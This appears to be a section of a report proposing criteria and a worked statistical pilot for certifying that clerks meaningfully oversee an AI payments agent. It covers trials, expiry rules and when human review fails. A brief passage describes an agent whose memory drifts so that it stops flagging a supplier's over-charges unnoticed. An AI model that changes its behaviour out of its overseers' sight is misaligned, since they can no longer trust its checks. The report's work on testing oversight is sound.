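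Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a full test takes 20 clerks a day and a half each, or 30 working days in total. If the agent changes every two weeks and the company repeats the test each time, testing will take 780 working days a year, more than three clerks' full-time work. With a four-year certificate, by contrast, the agent could change a hundred times before the certificate expires.

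The medical rule of retesting only the affected tasks depends on knowing which tasks a change affects. This is usually obvious with a redesigned button, but a new version of a language model can behave differently in places its developer never meant to change. The company could first run each new version on a stored set of invoices, without any clerks. If the agent makes the same kinds of mistake at about the same rate, and its screen and speed are unchanged, the clerks' earlier results are still reasonable evidence. If it makes a new kind of mistake, the clerks need to be tested on that kind before the company relies on them to catch it.

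## Possible certification criteria and a pilot that would test them

A company could fill in a checklist or run a trial to show that its clerks oversee the payments agent well. Langer and colleagues compare these two approaches for testing compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Checklists and trials

A checklist turns each legal requirement into an item that an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues suggest items such as whether the overseer has been told that people tend to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist costs little, and every company answers the same questions. Writing down who does what can also reveal problems that a trial would miss. When Gaube and colleagues used a template to document the oversight of a hiring system, they found that the system had two official overseers and that there was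 a risk neither would feel responsible.

A payments clerk can satisfy all three example items and still approve a fraudulent invoice. The list could be extended indefinitely without solving this. Langer and colleagues mention the skills an overseer needs and the maximum length of a shift as possible additions, but neither would measure whether the clerk catches fraudulent invoices.

A trial does measure this, but it needs people who can design and interpret studies of human behaviour, such as psychologists. Its result may not apply in another workplace, and comparing designs can take several studies. Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should repeat a trial, for instance after each update or when staff change.

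They suggest combining the checklist and the trial, perhaps by running a trial when the checklist gives no clear answer. It makes sense to start with the checklist, since there is no point in testing a clerk who lacks the authority to reject a payment. But where the overseer is the main protection against serious harm, the company should have to go through the trial even if it meets every item on the checklist.

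### Seven possible criteria

The criteria below are a proposal drawn from the experiments and existing regimes. No organisation is known to have adopted them, and every threshold in the worked example is invented. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and describes the supervision of agents as the largest remaining gap, because testers still lack criteria for adequate situation awareness, intervention time and workload.

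Such criteria could be useful before any law requires them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the high-risk rules apply in late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. A company buying an AI agent, or an insurer covering its losses, could write the criteria into a contract.

| Criterion | Measure | Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches serious errors | Catch rate for planted errors that would do serious harm | Lower confidence bound against a minimum | A few lucky catches can make a rate look high |
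| Raises few false alarms | False-alarm rate | Upper confidence bound against a ceiling | A clerk who rejects everything catches every error |
| Knows what is happening | Accuracy on probe questions at each of the three levels | A minimum for each level | A good total can hide a failure to foresee what the agent will do |
| Can take control | Share of caught errors put right within the time budget, leaving a safe state | Lower confidence bound against a minimum | A clerk may stop a payment but leave a fraudster's account on file |
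| Does no worse because of the AI | Catch rate on the AI's errors | The unaided baseline for similar errors | Wrong output can mislead people who would have been right alone |
| Has the same job as in the trial | Authority, workload, screen and other duties | Conditions during the trial | A clerk who passes with 400 payments a day may fail with 800 |
| Expires | An end date and a list of changes that require a retest | The calendar and the record of changes | Agents, staff and skills all change |

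The company has to define "serious" before the trial, for example as any error that would cost more than €1,000 or change a supplier's record. Otherwise a clerk who catches 90 misspelt addresses and misses ten frauds would have a catch rate of 90 per cent. A good result on one criterion should not make up for a bad result on another.

In the payments office, a "safe state" means that the agent has stopped, no wrong payment can still go out, the supplier's record is correct, and somebody knows which payments remain to be made.

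Military testing supports the requirement to match the trial to the job. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop held by ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, recommends matching test conditions to conditions of use and testing the person and the machine as one system.

The awareness criterion has the weakest support, because measured awareness correlates with performance at only about 0.26. It is still useful for detecting reviewers who rely on blanket rules. A clerk who rejects every new account number, for example, will miss a fraudster who inflates the amount instead. A company that finds this unconvincing could use the probe questions only for diagnosis, not for the pass mark, as nuclear evaluators do with some of their measures.

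### Why confidence and approval counts should not decide a pass

Confidence is easy to measure, but the programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident too. Requiring a minimum confidence score would also reward clerks for claiming to be sure.

Approval counts are ambiguous, as the two invented offices with the same approval rate showed, and requiring a minimum number of rejections doesn't help. If a company expected its clerks to reject 5 per cent of payments, each would have to reject 20 a day, whether or not anything was wrong with them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people who overrode an algorithm tended to make its decisions worse.

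*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean that oversight is good. It recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates and checking that overseers have the authority and time to decide freely. A sudden change in the approval rate is still a good reason to investigate.

### A pilot with 20 clerks

Suppose the payments company tests 20 clerks. Each checks 500 payments over a day and a quarter while answering the usual emails and phone calls. Five of the 500 contain a serious planted error, which matches the error rate the company expects at work. The errors are of many kinds and differ from clerk to clerk. Before the trial, the company decides that the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate must be at least 75 per cent.

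The clerks catch 82 of the 100 errors. That looks like a pass, but 100 errors are only a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a lower bound of

[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.82), n is the number of errors (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The formula gives about 73 per cent, so the clerks fail even if all 100 results are independent.

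The 100 results are probably not independent, because each clerk contributed five. If the correlation between results from the same clerk is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the 100 results are equivalent to about 56 independent ones. The lower bound then falls to about 70 per cent.

The clerks failed because the trial was too small to rule out a catch rate below 75 per cent for serious errors, although the best estimate is still 82 per cent. With the same correlation, 20 clerks would need to catch 87 of the 100 errors to pass. If the catch rate stayed at 82 per cent, the company would need to test about 53 clerks. A group whose true catch rate was 90 per cent would pass the 20-clerk trial about four times in five.

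The company has to choose its formula in advance. A one-sided bound, which uses z = 1.645, would be 74.9 per cent for independent results, and a manager who saw that figure might round it up to 75. The company also has to report every attempt, because clerks whose true rate is exactly 75 per cent have about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a single trial but about a 22 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

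The rest of the trial works as follows:

- *False alarms.* The clerks reject 495 of the 9,900 correct payments. The company's ceiling is 8 per cent, because it can look into about 32 wrongly rejected payments per clerk each day.
- *Awareness.* On a separate day, so that the questions cannot raise the catch rate, testers freeze each clerk's work three times and ask two questions for each level. That gives 120 answers per level.
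- *Control.* Testers follow each of the 82 caught errors until the clerk has put everything right or the time budget has run out.
- *Unaided baseline.* In another session, each clerk checks one set of payments with the agent and another by hand, with five planted errors in each. Half the clerks start by hand. Errors are more common here than at work, but equally so in both sets.

The bounds below assume a correlation of 0.2 within each person, except for false alarms, where it is 0.02.

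| Measure | Result | Bound | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 82 of 100 | 70% | At least 75% | Fail |
| Correct payments rejected | 495 of 9,900 | 7% | At most 8% | Pass |
| Probe answers: perceiving | 108 of 120 | 80% | At least 60% | Pass |
| Probe answers: understanding | 96 of 120 | 68% | At least 60% | Pass |
| Probe answers: projecting | 66 of 120 | 42% | At least 60% | Fail |
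| Caught errors put right in time | 71 of 82 | 75% | At least 80% | Fail |
| With the agent compared with by hand | 85 and 88 of 100 | 16 points worse | At most 10 points worse | Not shown |

The last row has a margin because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal. The clerks did 3 points worse with the agent, but the interval runs from about 16 points worse to 10 points better.

### What the company would change

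The clerks missed 18 serious errors, and the testers need to know which ones. If 11 of them were credit notes that the agent had overlooked, the screen should list each supplier's unused credit notes. If most were missed in the last hour of the day, the clerks need shorter sessions or more breaks. If four clerks missed nearly all of them, those four need training, and the company should check whether it has been giving them harder suppliers.

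The probe results show that the clerks can read the screen and mostly understand it, but often cannot foresee what the agent will do next. The catch rate does not show this, and a combined score for the three levels would have been 75 per cent, which looks acceptable. The company could teach clerks how the agent uses supplier records, or have the screen show which account the agent will use for next month's payment.

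Eleven caught errors did not end safely. Suppose that in seven of them the finance manager answered too late, and in the other four the clerk stopped the payment but left the fraudster's account in the supplier's record. Letting clerks withdraw payments themselves would help with the first seven, while training would not. For the other four, the software could restore the old account number whenever a clerk rejects a payment because the new account number is suspicious.

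The company needs more data on how clerks do with the agent compared with manual work before it redesigns anything. If a larger trial confirmed that clerks did much worse with the agent, the company could hide the agent's proposed amount until the clerk had worked out what was owed, and test whether that helped.

If the clerks had instead caught 95 errors but rejected 15 per cent of correct payments, they would probably need clearer information about what counts as suspicious. After any of these changes, the company needs another trial with new planted errors, because clerks may remember the old ones.

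### When the evidence expires

A passed trial covers one agent, one group of clerks and one way of working. Richard and colleagues explain that its result can go out of date even if nobody installs an update, because an agent with a lasting memory changes as it works, and what it stores affects what it does next. Testers normally assume that a result stays valid until someone formally changes the system.

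One of their examples is an agent that maintains a military situation report from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences along with its observations, and the next officer cannot tell them apart. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. In the payments office, a clerk might approve three invoices from a supplier that exceed their orders only because of a temporary fuel surcharge. The agent could conclude that this supplier is always allowed to charge more than the order says, and stop flagging its invoices.

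The company could wipe the agent's memory every night, but then it would also forget which suppliers bill in instalments. Richard and colleagues describe several ways to manage the change instead:

- keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when tested, and regularly comparing its behaviour with that of the working agent
- freezing the parts that act, such as those that send payments, while letting other parts adapt
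- agreeing in advance on a limited range of changes that do not need a new test
- requiring a new approval when the agent's behaviour changes, even if its software has not

For the first method, the company could run the frozen copy twice on the same 200 recent invoices, in a closed environment that cannot send payments. If the two runs disagree on four invoices, that is the agent's normal variation. If the working agent then disagrees with the frozen copy on 18, its memory has probably changed its behaviour. Someone then has to read those cases, because some of the changes may be improvements.

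Nobody knows how large a difference should trigger a retest, and Richard and colleagues list this among the main unresolved questions. They base their argument on published descriptions of agents and testing methods and have not demonstrated it in military operations. Many of the remedies they describe exist only in early papers.

A payments certificate could expire after 12 months, or earlier if any of these things happens:

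- the agent makes a serious error of a kind the trial did not include
- the company changes the screen, the clerks' authority or the time at which payments leave
- the number of payments per clerk rises by more than 10 per cent
- more than a quarter of the clerks have joined since the trial
- the catch rate for errors planted in ordinary work falls well below the trial result

The 12 months and the percentages are judgements, since no experiment described here measured how quickly a catch rate falls. The certificate also needs a named owner who can suspend it. Otherwise the clerks will probably keep using the agent after the certificate expires, because stopping it is inconvenient and is nobody's job. ARLIS notes that a developer's responsibility under a contract usually ends at delivery, which does not suit a system that keeps learning.

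### Whether a certificate makes a bad system look acceptable

Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot perform this oversight, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems seem safe. The policies also shift blame from the managers who chose a system to the people who operate it.

Green's examples include a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. He objects that if the score changes sentences, the court's concerns about fairness remain, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to use it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that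 the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

A trial addresses the part of this argument about ineffective oversight. Green wants governments to presume that oversight does not work until they have evidence that it does. He proposes laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will use the system, followed by monitoring after adoption.

But Green also argues that effective oversight can make matters worse, because it is harder to object to a system that violates people's rights when someone reliably corrects its mistakes. A higher catch rate does not address this objection, since a recruiter could correct every case in which an AI system misapplied its ranking rule even though the rule itself was unfair to applicants.

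The certificate should depend on a separate written decision, signed by a senior manager, that the company should be using the system at all. Green would also require public review and approval of that decision when a government uses the system. Even then, some managers will cite the certificate to dismiss critics whose objection has nothing to do with errors. This risk is small when the system pays invoices and much larger when it ranks people.

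### Whether the trial resembles ordinary work

People may do better when they know they are being tested, as the breast-screening radiologists did in the laboratory. A company should therefore treat the result of an announced trial as a likely overestimate, and check it by planting a few errors in ordinary work after telling staff that it will do so.

With one planted error per clerk every two weeks, 20 clerks would produce 520 results a year. If results from the same clerk have a correlation of 0.2, those are equivalent to about 87 independent results, enough to detect a large fall in the share of errors caught. If that share is clearly lower in ordinary work than in the trial, the certificate should be based on the lower figure.

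Clerks will also get to know the planted errors. The company can keep adding new kinds, but the errors that testers invent may still be easier to catch than the ones the agent makes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write, defend and test software, offers a way to measure this:

ratio = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

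A ratio of 1 means the planted errors are a fair substitute. If the ratio is above 1, the trial overstates how well oversight works.

The ratio rises above 1 when the same cases are difficult for both the agent and the clerk. Suppose half of all invoices are simple and half are complicated. The agent gets 1 per cent of the simple ones wrong and 9 per cent of the complicated ones, or 5 per cent on average. Clerks miss 10 per cent of errors in simple invoices and 50 per cent in complicated ones. Testers who plant errors equally in both will measure a miss rate of 30 per cent, and will expect 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 per cent of all payments to go out wrong. The true figure is

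0.5 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.50 = 2.3 per cent

The clerks miss 46 per cent of the agent's own errors, so the ratio is 46/30, or about 1.5. It could rise further if the clerks see the agent's answer before forming their own view. Ghanem presents his main claims as hypotheses to test, so a company should measure the ratio instead of assuming a value.

The pilot needs a set of the agent's real mistakes. A specialist could find some by rechecking several thousand past payments without a time limit, and the testers could then show them to clerks who had not seen them. The specialist will miss some mistakes, probably the ones clerks would also miss.

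### Who chooses the thresholds

Statistics cannot settle whether 75 per cent is good enough, because that depends on how much loss a company can accept. Suppose four of a clerk's 400 daily payments are faulty and each would cost the company €500. If the clerk catches three, the company loses €500 a day per clerk. A company may accept that loss because hiring more clerks would cost more, or it may be unable to afford it.

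Setting no threshold is also a value judgement, because it means accepting any catch rate. With a threshold, other people can at least see what the company has accepted. Richard and colleagues distinguish between producing test data, judging the data against criteria, and deciding whether to use the system. Someone outside the test team normally makes the last decision. At the payments company, a senior manager could set the threshold in writing before the trial, so that neither the testers nor the clerks' supervisor can adjust it afterwards.

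Who suffers from the remaining errors also matters. The payments company bears most of its own losses, but a job applicant excluded by a faulty ranking has no say in how many such errors the employer tolerates. The case for a regulator to set the minimum is therefore stronger in hiring.

### Companies with three clerks

The sessions in the worked pilot would take each clerk nearly three days, or about 55 working days in total, and the company would also have to pay someone to design them. Langer and colleagues worry that such testing could become an undue burden. They also point out that a lack of clear standards hurts small businesses most, because they have no compliance department to interpret the law and may avoid AI altogether.

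A company with three clerks could not pass even if it had the money, because at a correlation of 0.2, three people can never provide more than the equivalent of 15 independent results.

The provider could instead run the full trial with clerks from many of its customers and publish the results for each kind of error. A small company would then use a checklist to confirm that its screen, workload and rules on authority match those in the trial. This is less reliable than testing its own clerks.

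A short trial run by the company itself would be too small to justify a certificate, but it could still show that the company should not rely on its clerks. If three clerks catch only 12 of 30 planted errors, the upper end of the confidence interval for their detection rate is about 68 per cent, which is below the required 75.

### When a person should not be the safeguard

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is not achievable. A certification body needs an answer, or it will come under pressure to lower its thresholds until somebody passes. It should be able to refuse to count human oversight as a safeguard where that oversight can't be meaningful.

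The company would then have to assess the agent as though nobody were checking it. In the example above, the expected loss would be €2,000 instead of €500 a day for every 400 payments. The company could reduce this by having software hold every payment to a new account until an employee has telephoned the supplier on a known number. It could also limit the agent to simple invoices and return the complicated ones to clerks who match them by hand, or stop using the agent.

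Green's proposal suggests how to choose. He accepts that a decision could be mostly or entirely automated if it needs little human judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, and notes that too much human involvement in such a decision might make the results worse. He thinks people should decide without the algorithm when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is not trustworthy. Paying a fixed monthly rent is close to the first case, while deciding whether a supplier's late delivery justifies withholding half the price is closer to the second.

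Once Article 14 applies, the company could not drop oversight of its recruitment system, because the Act requires it. If recruiters failed the trial and no redesign helped, the company should stop using the system.

Refusing to rely on the clerk also changes who is responsible. The clerk might still check the payments and would sometimes spot a mistake. But if clerks missed most frauds of a certain kind in a trial, the company could no longer fairly blame a clerk for approving one.
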